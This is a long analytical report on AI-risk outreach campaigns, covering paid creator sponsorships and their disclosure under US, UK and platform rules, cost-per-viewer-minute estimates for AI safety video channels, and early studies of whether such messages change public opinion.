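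A campaign can also advise on a video that someone else makes. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, advised on one that has had more than four million views. An adviser can correct mistakes and suggest better examples, but the creator can ignore the advice, which protects the creator's independence better than a sponsorship does.

It also makes the adviser's contribution hard to measure. A popular creator might have got four million views without any help, so CeSIA can't count them as its own reach. To show what it added, CeSIA could list the errors it corrected or the arguments the creator included at its suggestion.

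### Ordinary people as messengers

FLI has also recruited people who are not professional creators. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for stricter rules on advanced AI, with an initial budget of up to $8 million. The first round of advertising covered Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and North Carolina accounted for $1.2 million. Two of the main advertisements showed farmers, carpenters, young parents and children on bicycles, with almost no technology.

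The public relations firm People First recruits messengers for the campaign. Huxiu found that the firm used its sign-up page to seek construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, and that the page repeatedly mentioned hard work, family, faith and freedom. The number of followers did not matter. Participants prepared posts within a common framework, revised them and published them, and the firm paid for each piece within 10 to 15 working days. A campaign that supplies the framework and handles revisions has much more control than one that gives a grant.

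Huxiu calls this buying the appearance of public opinion. Whether it is astroturfing depends on what creators tell viewers. A teacher isn't pretending to be spontaneous if they worry about AI and say that a campaign paid for the video. If creators hide the payment, viewers may mistake 50 such videos for 50 independent opinions.

Election campaigns show how this kind of recruitment can go wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a woman who lived in Missouri posted paid videos for a Senate candidate in which she complained about prices "here in Michigan". An AI-risk campaign that pays by the post should check that creators who present themselves as builders or parents really are.

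FLI's announcement also quoted Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with an AI chatbot. Garcia had already sued AI companies and appeared at congressional hearings, so she was not a spokesperson hired for the announcement. Huxiu argues that experts can dispute a technical forecast, but that nobody can judge a bereaved mother's story by the same standard. Her story is strong evidence about chatbots and children but little evidence about extinction. Viewers moved by it may want child-safety rules without having any view on superintelligence.

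### What the law requires

American disclosure rules were written for people who sell things. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s Endorsement Guides call for disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a marketer that many consumers would not expect and that would affect how they judged the endorsement. Payment usually counts. According to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, the disclosure must be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary people to understand. The Guides do not have the force of law, but they explain how the FTC applies the law against deceptive advertising.

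The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025) refers to a connection with "the seller of the advertised product". The definition of a product includes services, brands, companies and whole industries, but a non-profit that pays for a warning about extinction is not obviously selling any of these. A paid video promoting MIRI's book would be covered because a book is a product, but one asking viewers to write to a senator almost certainly would not be. A free course or careers service is harder to classify. Since an industry can count as a product, the Guides might cover some paid praise of AI tools but not a paid warning about them.

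Agencies that hire creators read the rules in much the same way. Currant Social's *FEC Disclosure for Political & Advocacy Content*, a briefing for creators, says that the FTC's requirements cover only commerce and that the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates money in federal elections, has no disclosure requirement for creators. Creators can therefore decide whether and how to disclose paid advocacy, though the agency says no client should press them to hide it.

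Some states do require disclosure of paid political posts. Austin (2026), in *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters*, counted two, California and Texas. Later the same month, The Philadelphia Inquirer counted four and noted that their rules apply only to state and local races. These rules normally wouldn't cover a general warning about AI, but they could cover a paid video that backs a candidate for governor because of her position on AI. California's rule was slow to enforce because the state had to seek a court order. A bill under discussion in August 2026 would have let the state impose fines of up to $5,000 per violation.

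In Britain, where ControlAI is based, the Advertising Standards Authority treats a creator's post as an advertisement if a brand paid for it and had some control over the content. Such a post must be obviously recognisable as an advertisement. Consumer law requires creators to disclose payment for promoting a product even if the payer had no control over the content. Both sets of rules mainly cover goods and services, and the Authority's code exempts advertisements meant to influence voters in an election or referendum. The code applies more clearly to a paid video that asks for donations than to one that only argues for a ban on superintelligence.

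Even where the rules clearly apply, many creators don't follow them. Gies College of Business (2026) reports that Zhang, one of its academics, found that fewer than half of YouTube influencers followed the FTC's guidance. Campaigners therefore can't rely on creators to disclose a payment unprompted. They need to require disclosure in the contract and check for it in the finished video.

### What the platforms require

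YouTube's rules cover more than American law does. Creators must declare paid promotion when they upload a video, and YouTube then shows viewers a short notice at the start. YouTube counts content as sponsored if someone else financed it to promote a message, so creators must declare a paid episode about AI risk even if nothing is for sale.

TikTok forbids creators to accept money for political content. It might not treat a general explanation of AI risk as political, but it would be much more likely to remove a paid video against a particular bill. The ban can also make disclosures harder to find. Sander Jennings, an influencer whom Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California paid $22,000, said he and the campaign had agreed to disclose the payment in the comments so that TikTok wouldn't remove the post. Some of the campaign's disclosures ended up in a hidden section for comments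 that might be offensive, where hardly any viewers would see them. If an honest label would get a video about AI risk removed, the campaign behind it should publish the video on another platform.

### How to label a video about AI risk

FLI requires every creator it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". The rule is stricter than American law, though it lets creators choose the wording and position of the disclosure. If FLI had funded the offer to Hossenfelder, hiding the source of the money would have broken this rule.

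ControlAI's role in the SciShow episode was not secret either, since the essay's complaint depends on people being able to find out who paid. But viewers cannot tell from "sponsored by" whether the sponsor bought a mention, chose the subject or approved every sentence. A fuller label, if accurate, might be "ControlAI paid for this episode and suggested the subject; we wrote the script". The presenter should say it near the beginning, because many viewers never open the description and others may cut the video into clips.

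Disclosure may do less harm than campaigners fear. Shaka Smith, an influencer with over 700,000 followers, began a paid video for Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California with the words "This is an ad". He told Austin that only a few followers objected and that he thought his posts had an effect, though he isn't a neutral judge of his own work. A campaign could find out more by showing the same video to two groups from a paid panel, one with a prominent label and one without, and telling the second group afterwards who had funded it.

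Disclosing funding late can do more harm than disclosing it at the start. NBC News ran a story that mentioned FLI, written by a journalist on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gets part of its money from FLI. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that OpenAI complained about who had paid the journalist, and that NBC quietly added a note. OpenAI didn't object to the reporting itself, but the funding became a separate story. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which covered the Berkeley camp and told its readers about the connection with the fellowship.

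### Borrowed trust

Campaigners pay creators largely because viewers trust them, and Smith's story shows how well this can work. He had not chosen a candidate until a trusted friend told him to look into Steyer, whom the friend had been paid to post about. Smith liked what he found and made two paid advertisements for an audience that he said "kind of trust my voice".

This is also the main argument against paying creators. People trust a friend or a favourite presenter partly because they assume nobody has paid for the opinion. A campaign that pays a creator benefits from trust the creator spent years earning, and if the arrangement looks bad, the creator may lose more than the campaign does. Suzanne Lambert, a political influencer who says she has never taken money for an endorsement, told The New York Times that people "don't know what's real anymore", in the article The Philadelphia Inquirer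 reprinted. Hidden payments can make viewers suspicious even of unpaid creators, including those who warn about AI because they are worried.

Many paid creators say they accept money only for views they already hold. That is a fair reply to the charge of lying, but payment can still bias their work. They may cover a subject more often or leave out an awkward qualification. Viewers also hear more from the side with the larger budget, and companies and investors on the other side of the AI debate can pay creators too.

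Green's defence is different, because he does not fully share his sponsor's fears. He told The Washington Post in a statement that he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of views about AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Bernie Sanders, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said he took all of these views seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

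The interviews are good evidence that ControlAI did not buy Green's opinions. They are less useful to people who watched only the SciShow episode, which presented the sponsor's concern and sent viewers to the sponsor's website. Many of the episode's 1.8 million views must have come from people who never saw the interviews. Green could have answered most of the objection by saying in the episode what he later told The Washington Post, that he takes the warnings seriously but doubts the worst of them. ControlAI might not have liked that, but a sponsor that wants to benefit from a presenter's credibility has good reason to let him give his own opinion.

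## Counting reach, cost and follow-up

Campaign groups publish view counts far more often than costs, and they rarely report what viewers did afterwards. A sponsor who has paid for 1.8 million views can't tell from that number whether the money would have bought more attention elsewhere. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) seems to be the first public attempt to compare channels by cost. Marcus Abramovitch gives out grants through the donation website Manifund, and his co-author is Manifund's Austin Chen, who signs with his first name. They wanted something like GiveWell, which estimates how much good health charities do per dollar and publishes its calculations.

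### The formula

The estimate multiplies viewer minutes by three weights and divides the result by cost:

(views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × agreement) ÷ cost

Abramovitch calls everything before the division sign "quality-adjusted viewer minutes". The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world and higher for viewers with more influence, money or talent. He expected most weights to fall between 1 and 10.

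Fidelity is how well a video gets its message across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Someone who would trade two minutes of a video for one minute of a Miles video gives the first video a fidelity of 0.5. Agreement runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the evaluator's aims. A person who most wants viewers to change careers might give 0.5 to a video that argues for a pause in AI development, and −1 to one that argues for faster development.

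Suppose a 12-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, for a total of 400,000 viewer minutes. Weights of 4, 0.5 and 0.75 multiply to 1.5, which raises the total to 600,000 weighted minutes. If the video cost $4,000, that is 150 weighted minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch wrote a program to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed that people watched 33% of each video unless the creator sent him better data. He counted unpaid work as a cost at its market value, and subtracted any income from advertisements and sponsors. By this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Drew Spartz's channel AI Species, the podcast Cognitive Revolution and well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes did best. Most long podcasts and short clips did worse.

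In a comment on the estimate, Michael Dickens used the same data to rank the channels by views per dollar. The table lists his results beside the costs Abramovitch used.

| Channel | Cost | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 |
| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | $500,000 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, less $500,000 in revenue | 23 |
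| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

Trazzi's clips ranked first by views but did badly by minutes watched. Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first, which would mean that counting minutes overrates long videos. Abramovitch thought later minutes mattered only slightly less, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long. Rational Animations, which makes animated films, scored low mainly because it had spent more than all the other channels combined.

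### Compared with buying attention

Abramovitch compared his results with three ways of paying for attention directly:

- A campaign could pay people to watch. At the average global income, about $6 an hour, a dollar buys 10 viewer minutes.
- Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about $0.03 for a view of about 15 seconds, which comes to 8 viewer minutes per dollar.
- A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans. That is also about 8 viewer minutes per dollar, or 24 with an audience weight of 3.

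The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 150 to 300 includes all three weights and the first two alternatives include none. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch for training new creators, uses an unweighted figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. That is still 12 to 15 times the figures for the alternatives, which leave out production costs. But a campaign can't buy another hit video on demand, as it can buy another million minutes of advertising at roughly the same price.

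Mox's use of the figure is also optimistic, because the figure comes from channels that had already found an audience, and a programme for beginners has to pay for the ones who never do. A commenter on the estimate made the same point about failed channels. Manifund also had a stake in the estimate. When Austin and Abramovitch introduced it in Manifund's newsletter, they noted that AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might fund more of them.

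Newspapers and magazines may do as well as YouTube. Otto, founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which has mostly worked through the traditional press, estimated the Observatory's result at 254 minutes per dollar before any weighting. He assumed 57 seconds of reading for a short article and 123 for a long one, and multiplied these times mostly by circulation figures. As he conceded, this probably overstates the number of readers, because few people who buy a paper read every article in it.

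### *Writing Doom*

A short film shows how much the answer depends on a few inputs. *Writing Doom* (2024), by Suzy Shepherd, is set among television writers who have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season. It won a contest run by FLI. A reader of the estimate worked out its score from 507,000 views, a length of 27 minutes, a guess that people watched a third of it, and the $20,000 grand prize:

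507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 viewer minutes

4,563,000 ÷ $20,000 = 228 viewer minutes per dollar

The cost is the weak input. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined*, the contest was meant to award $50,000 among five winners, and FLI added the grand prize because the film had impressed it so much. The $20,000 therefore doesn't show what the film cost to make. The film was probably cheap. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"*, Shepherd said she set it in one room because she had no time for anything complicated. Trazzi guessed that she had spent less than $20,000, but thought the total would be higher if it included her time.

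The number of views has also changed. *Development time for next film project* (Shepherd, 2026), a request for $10,000, put it at 1.2 million in October 2026. The table gives viewer minutes per dollar for three possible costs. The highest, $70,000, is the total prize money FLI awarded, some of which went to the other winners.

| Cost | 507,000 views, a third watched | 507,000 views, a tenth watched | 1.2 million views, a third watched | 1.2 million views, a tenth watched |
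|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 456 | 137 | 1,080 | 324 |
| $20,000 | 228 | 68 | 540 | 162 |
| $70,000 | 65 | 20 | 154 | 46 |

The highest result is more than 50 times the lowest. Viewers are more likely to have watched a third of the film than a tenth, because they watched about a third of the two AI in Context videos, which are of similar length. The creator of a YouTube video can look up the true share in seconds, so a funder doesn't have to guess. The rise in views over time is harder to allow for. The film's score more than doubled in about a year with no further spending on production, and any ranking of old and new work on a single day will favour the older work.

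### Unpaid work and missing minutes

The sharpest dispute was over Trazzi's TikTok clips. The estimate for them was 18 minutes per dollar, and Trazzi replied that the right figure was 389. He called both numbers quality-adjusted, but both appear to be plain viewer minutes, because he later compared the same 18 with an unweighted figure.

Two corrections produced the jump. Trazzi counted only the four weeks of work his grant had covered, at $2,000 a week, for a total of $8,000. He also had far more viewing time than Abramovitch had assumed. Abramovitch rejected the lower cost and raised his own figure to $26,000, to cover the 13 weeks since Trazzi's first clip. He explained that he had included the value of everyone's unpaid time because creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves. Trazzi accepted this for the sake of argument. His 4.15 million viewer minutes divided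 by $26,000 comes to about 160 per dollar.

Abramovitch was right about the cost, since a donor who wants the work to continue will eventually have to pay for it. But the result still rose about ninefold, almost entirely because of the viewing time. Dividing minutes by views would have caught the error. At 217 views and 18 minutes per dollar, the average view would have lasted five seconds, yet many of Trazzi's most popular clips ran for more than a minute. Abramovitch had asked for viewer minutes and received only view counts. Trazzi was away from his computer at the time and had offered to help if the authors delayed publication.

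Miles had a similar complaint. Abramovitch credited him with 31.6 million viewer minutes at a cost of $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. Miles reported 46.4 million minutes on his own channel and estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a computer science channel. He thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants, though he relied on an AI research tool for that total. His figures would give about 479 minutes per dollar, 15 times Abramovitch's estimate.

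That is probably too high. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to cover ten years of Miles's time at $100,000 a year, with Trazzi's time counted the same way. Computerphile also has its own costs and audience, so Miles can't fairly claim every minute at no expense. If only his own channel counts and the cost stays at $1 million, the result is 46. But one commenter pointed out that some of Miles's grants had paid for projects other than videos, which would lower the cost of the videos.

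Revenue causes a different problem. Abramovitch subtracted Cognitive Revolution's $500,000 of income from its $750,000 of costs, which tripled its score. If the podcast had earned another $250,000, its net cost would have been zero and the formula would have required dividing by zero. He admitted that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his method. This matters less to a donor than it seems, because a show that covers its own costs doesn't need a donation.

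### Minutes nobody watched

Abramovitch's assumption that people watch 33% of a video is too high for podcasts. Trazzi reported about 40% for one of his good 12-minute videos, but an average of 12% for his most viewed podcasts. A two-hour interview with 10,000 views would count as 400,000 viewer minutes at 33%, and 144,000 at 12%. Abramovitch replied that he had started on a better rule based on length, but stopped when creators began sending him real data. The ranking is therefore more accurate for creators who sent data, and still assumes 33% for the rest.

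Guesses can be far off, as the estimate for the FLI podcast shows. It used 17 million views and a cost of $500,000. Trazzi pointed out that the 17 million views were for FLI's whole channel, and that about 12 million came from three films about killer drones and nuclear war. He counted roughly one million for the podcast, which would cut its views per dollar from about 35 to 2. Abramovitch agreed that he had used the whole channel, and said FLI had not yet answered him. If the estimate includes the films' views, it should also include their production budgets.

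Trazzi also suspected that some podcasts had bought part of their audience. A video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has 0.25 likes per 100 views, which he thought was 20 to 40 times too low for viewers who had found it without paid promotion. Abramovitch saw no problem with advertising, because the cost already includes that spending. He added that advertisements work badly unless people also like the video.

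His answer holds only if the viewing time is real. Suppose the makers of an hour-long podcast buy views at $0.03 each, and those viewers all leave after 15 seconds. A dollar then buys about 8 viewer minutes, but a formula that credits each view with a third of the hour gives 667. A campaign can avoid this error by listing bought and organic views separately, with the minutes watched for each.

### Who decides the weights

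Corrections to viewing time can be checked, but the weights are matters of judgement, and they vary more than most of the data. Abramovitch gave Miles an audience weight of 12, and Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition, so his combined weight was 12. Trazzi's TikTok clips got 0.1, so one minute of watching Miles counted as much as two hours of watching the clips.

Trazzi proposed weights of 3 for his audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for agreement, which multiply to about 1. He pointed to his older audience in rich countries, and argued that the clips with the most viewing time were long enough to make a point properly. His weights leave the estimate of 160 viewer minutes per dollar almost unchanged, while Abramovitch's reduce it to 16, which is little better than paying people to watch.

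Miles got his high weight because Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Abramovitch met most of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a weekly social event, and he acknowledged that this biased the sample. Trazzi objected that Miles had been almost the only AI safety YouTuber for eight years, so people in the field were bound to name him. To a recruiter, those three careers matter more than many millions of idle views. But a survey of people who already know about AI safety can't measure what share of Miles's viewers joined them.

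Advertising prices give one measure of what a view is worth. Spartz reported that YouTube advertising pays about $3 to $10 per 1,000 views of a long video, and that short clips are worth 10 to 100 times less per view. Much of that gap comes from length. A ten-minute view lasts 20 times as long as a 30-second one, so a minute of short video might be worth between a fifth as much and twice as much as a minute of long video. Advertisers also pay to reach people who buy things, who may not be the people a campaign needs.

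Abramovitch invited readers to copy his spreadsheet and enter their own weights. This is the best way to use the estimate, since PauseAI and a careers charity ought to reach different rankings. A campaign should choose its weights before it sees the results.

### The next video

The estimate divides everything a channel has achieved by everything it has spent. A donor needs to know what the next dollar will achieve, which may be very different from this average. Abramovitch acknowledged this and offered the averages as a benchmark.

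When the estimate came out, AI in Context had released only its *AI 2027* video and a trailer. Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours warned in the comments that people should expect "a lot of regression to the mean", meaning that a more ordinary result usually follows an exceptional one. In December 2025, 80,000 Hours published figures for the second video as well, which made it possible to test her warning.

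| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Viewer minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |
| Cost per new subscriber | $0.81 | $3.48 |

The last two rows are calculated from the charity's totals. The second video cost slightly more than the first and returned about a quarter as many minutes per dollar, which was still about 18 times as many as YouTube advertising. A donor who had relied on the first video alone would have greatly overestimated the second video's return, but funding it would still have been a reasonable choice.

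The cost figures are also less certain than they look. In September 80,000 Hours had put the total for the first video at $126,000, with almost the same direct costs, so most of the later increase came from pricing staff time differently. It counted about 450 staff hours, and assumed the same for the second video without asking. Over nine weeks, 450 hours is 50 a week, little more than one full-time employee works. If the true number was twice that, the first video cost about $270,000 and its result falls to 311.

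Averages undervalue young channels because they don't account for future growth. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, argued that most of his show's value lay in the chance that it would grow, and that a ranking by early results would have missed many later successes. Abramovitch left out future growth because every creator would argue that their own channel was going to grow. As a compromise, Dickens suggested trusting a channel's average more as it publishes more videos and checking whether its views are rising.

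### What an hour of watching is worth

80,000 Hours already used the time people spend reading its website as a measure of success. It calculated that the two videos cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour watched, though the totals in the table give $0.42 for the second. It could say only that an hour of video was worth somewhere between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour of reading.

Video viewers are less likely than readers to be the people the charity wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention, but more of the credit for reaching them belongs to the video. Dividing by the charity's range of 1/300 to 1/3 raises the cost from $0.11 to between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading, and from $0.39 to between $1.17 and $117.

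80,000 Hours considers the cost low even at 1/300, compared with other programmes it thinks worthwhile. It did not give those programmes' costs alongside the claim, so outsiders can't check it, and a cost limit could easily fall between $33 and $117. The range also doesn't suit other campaigns. A group that wants the public to have heard of AI risk has no reason to compare a video with reading about careers.

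### From watching to acting

Viewer minutes are a stand-in for what campaigns want people to do. The founder of Lens Academy, which teaches an introductory course on AI safety, made this case to creators at the Berkeley camp in 2026. Viewers who become worried but change nothing have not reduced the risk, and so neither has the person who made the video. The founder advised creators to ask for a specific action and count how many people take it:

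clicks = views × share of viewers who click

Raising the share of viewers who click can lower the number of views. A request at the start of a video may drive some people away but reach many who would have left before the end. If it cuts views from 100,000 to 40,000 and raises the share who click from 0.5% to 2%, clicks rise from 500 to 800. The founder recommended counting clicks per month across the whole channel, because some videos may build an audience without asking for anything, and others then make requests of that audience.

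Click counts can also mislead, because an easy request gets more clicks than a difficult one. The founder warned against replacing a useful action with a popular one. The founder also runs an introductory course, and so has an interest in advising others to send viewers to one. The argument for that advice is that people write letters and donate more reliably after 25 hours of study than after a single video. That seems likely, but most people who click will never finish the 25 hours, and the founder gave no completion rates.

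Few campaigns have published how many of their viewers act. The best figure comes from Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel that made a video in May 2025 about emailing elected representatives with ControlAI's tool. In the discussion of Abramovitch and Austin's estimate, Trazzi reported that about 80,000 views had led to some 2,000 emails, or 2.5 per 100 views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations got about 1.4 million views but, as Trazzi understood from people at ControlAI, led to many fewer emails. If it led to fewer than 2,000, its rate was below 0.15 per 100 views.

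Trazzi thought Siliconversations did better because the whole video was about sending the email, whereas other creators put a link in the description. The audience may also have mattered, since people who follow a small channel are often more committed than those who find a big one through recommendations. If each person sent about five messages, the average for ControlAI's tools, the 2,000 emails would have come from about 400 people, or one person for every 200 views.

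Following a channel is a much easier step. When Trazzi described his most popular clip, it had 1.4 million views and 11,000 people had started following him. That is about 0.8 new followers per 100 views, compared with 2.2 for AI in Context's first video. Followers have agreed only to see more videos, so a campaign still has to ask them for anything else. 80,000 Hours gave no figures for newsletter sign-ups or job applications from its videos, and said it lacked good data on who watches them or whether they change what people do.

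A campaign can plan by estimating the share of people who go from each step to the next, then replacing each guess as results arrive. Suppose one view in 100 leads to a click, one click in 10 to a newsletter sign-up, and one sign-up in 50 to a job application. The *AI 2027* video's 8.9 million views would then produce 178 applications at about $900 each. If only one view in 1,000 led to a click, there would be about 18 applications at $9,000 each. These rates are invented, but they show that a recruiter has more to gain from measuring clicks than from arguing about the weights.

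### Sharing out the credit

Even a complete record of actions would not show which video caused them. Abramovitch thinks people often need one to three years of contact with a set of ideas before they change careers. By then they have usually come across the ideas in many places. Trazzi learned about the *AI 2027* scenario from a podcast, then read it, then watched Spartz's video and 80,000 Hours' video, and understood more each time. If someone like him took a job in AI safety, the people behind the podcast, the scenario and each video could all report one recruit, and adding up their reports would count the same person four times.

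Tracking links credit only the last step before a visit. Someone who watches a video on a phone and types the charity's address into a laptop a week later counts as an ordinary visitor. Asking people how they heard of an organisation catches some of these cases, but people forget, and they are more likely to name a memorable presenter than a dull email that arrived at the right moment.

Some people who act after watching a video would have acted anyway. If 100 viewers apply for careers advice and 60 of them were already on the charity's mailing list, the video may have caused far fewer than 100 applications. Organisations can ask applicants what else they had seen and what they would probably have done without the video, and publish an estimated range for the number of applications the video caused, based on the answers.

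Letters to legislators allow a better test because each writer lives in a known district. A campaign could advertise a video in a randomly chosen half of its target districts, then compare how many people write to their representatives in each half. This would measure only the effect of paid views, but it would not rely on people remembering what they had watched.

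## Whether exposure changes opinion

Many people who watch a whole video about AI risk, or even write to a legislator afterwards, already agreed with it, so researchers have to measure opinion directly to find out whether a campaign persuades anyone. The trials so far suggest that one article or a handful of headlines can make people rate AI as more dangerous, but only by a modest amount. No trial of an AI-risk message seems to have surveyed the same people again weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

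### Hearing, believing, ranking and acting

Campaigners hope for four results. People may hear of AI risk for the first time, come to believe it is likely, rank it above their other concerns, or do something about it. A campaign can achieve one of these without the others.

The gap between believing AI could cause extinction and ranking it as a top issue is especially wide. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who named AI did not think extinction likely, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

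To measure awareness of AI risk, the Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware. In the summer of 2026, 34% of about 300 Americans mentioned one of these, according to its report *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The open question avoids suggesting AI to respondents. But someone who knows the argument well and rejects it counts as unaware, so the figure depends on both whether people have heard of the risk and whether they believe in it.

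Questions about concern produce much higher figures. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, cites polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. It is easy to say yes to such a question, and a person can be concerned about a disaster they think has a 1% chance of happening. The 60% quoted by a campaigner and the 6% quoted by a critic may therefore both be accurate.

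### Why researchers need a comparison group

Some people who agree with a video after watching it would have agreed without it. Asking viewers for their opinion both before and after the video helps, but their answers may also change because they have thought about the question twice, heard some news in between or guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

To test whether a message changes opinion, researchers split people at random, show the message to one group and something else (or nothing) to the other, and ask both groups the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

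View counts and comments cannot replace such a test, because they come from people who chose to watch or comment. A video about extinction can get millions of views and thousands of grateful comments from people who already agreed with it.

The Harvard event of March 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a before-and-after survey. Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk, then answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and from the audience after that. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper about the results, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range among the seven that people could choose from. Most people, 61%, did not change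 their answer.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. It makes sense that people with more to learn would change their minds more often, but they may also have been more willing to give the answer the speaker wanted, a kind of social pressure acknowledged in the paper. And 40 people answered only the first survey, so if those who disliked the talk left early, their views are missing from the second. A second audience that heard a talk on another subject would have helped to separate the talk's effect from these other explanations.

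*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also found little change in AI experts' views after giving them short readings about AI safety. The experts generally liked the readings, and their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to show that the readings had any effect. A campaign can easily mistake this kind of approval for persuasion.

### A chatbot's score out of ten

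The AI Safety and Governance Fund, which advertises on Reddit, also runs a chatbot that argues with visitors about AI risk. Visitors can rate a reply by answering "How helpful was this?" on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The average answer was 4.46 and the median was 5. The fund concludes that users came nearly halfway to completely changing their minds.

The question doesn't support that conclusion. It asks about helpfulness, and only the label at the top of the scale mentions a change of mind. Someone who found the chatbot fairly useful and still thinks AI is harmless might reasonably give it a 5. People who already agreed have no good answer, and AIGSI and AISGF mention one who chose 0 for that reason. The score may therefore be too low for some users and too high for others. Visitors also chose whether to start the conversation and whether to rate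 it.

The Fund would learn more if it asked visitors how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, gave a random half of them a conversation about something else, and then repeated the question.

### The first tests of news items

The Existential Risk Observatory ran the first substantial tests of AI-risk coverage around the time ChatGPT came out. *Paper Summary* describes a study in which the Observatory's Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They were split into ten groups of 50, and each group saw one article or video. Afterwards, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did.

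Georgiadis also reported that awareness increased in 40% of participants, and in up to 64% for one item. She counted people as more aware if they named AI for the first time or moved it up their list of likely causes of extinction, but didn't subtract those who moved it down. If people had answered carelessly, with as many moving AI down as up, she would still have recorded an increase. The average estimates are better evidence because falls in some people's answers cancel out rises in others'.

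In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* raised the average estimate by 11 percentage points, interviews on CNN and CNBC raised it by about 9, and a Fox News article by about 4. The Observatory suggested that outlets people trust are more persuasive, since *The Economist* increased awareness in 52% of its readers and the two Fox News items in only about 30%.

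Each group had only 50 people, so those percentages represent 26 people and about 15. The items also differed in length, argument and speaker, and a Fox News video raised the average estimate about as much as *The Economist* did. These results are too weak a basis for choosing a campaign's media partners.

Neither study had a control group, and both measured opinion immediately after exposure. The public has also changed since then. In December 2022 only about 7% of participants named AI before seeing anything, compared with 34% in the summer of 2026. People who have already heard the argument several times may change their opinions less.

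### Two randomised trials

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a better-designed experiment, which Johanna ran for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read an article explaining how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version was frightening, one was hopeful about solutions, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was the control.

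The frightening article raised people's sense of danger the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated existential risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low.

All three versions of the article produced more support for regulation than the control. The hopeful version did slightly better than the other two, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful version thought regulation more likely to work and found the article more credible. The frightening version won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. A group such as PauseAI might therefore choose a different article from a group that wants a new regulator, even if they agree about the danger.

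Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that each tone had only one article, so some other difference between the articles, such as a clearer example, could have produced the result. The comparison with the control group is more reliable than the comparisons between tones.

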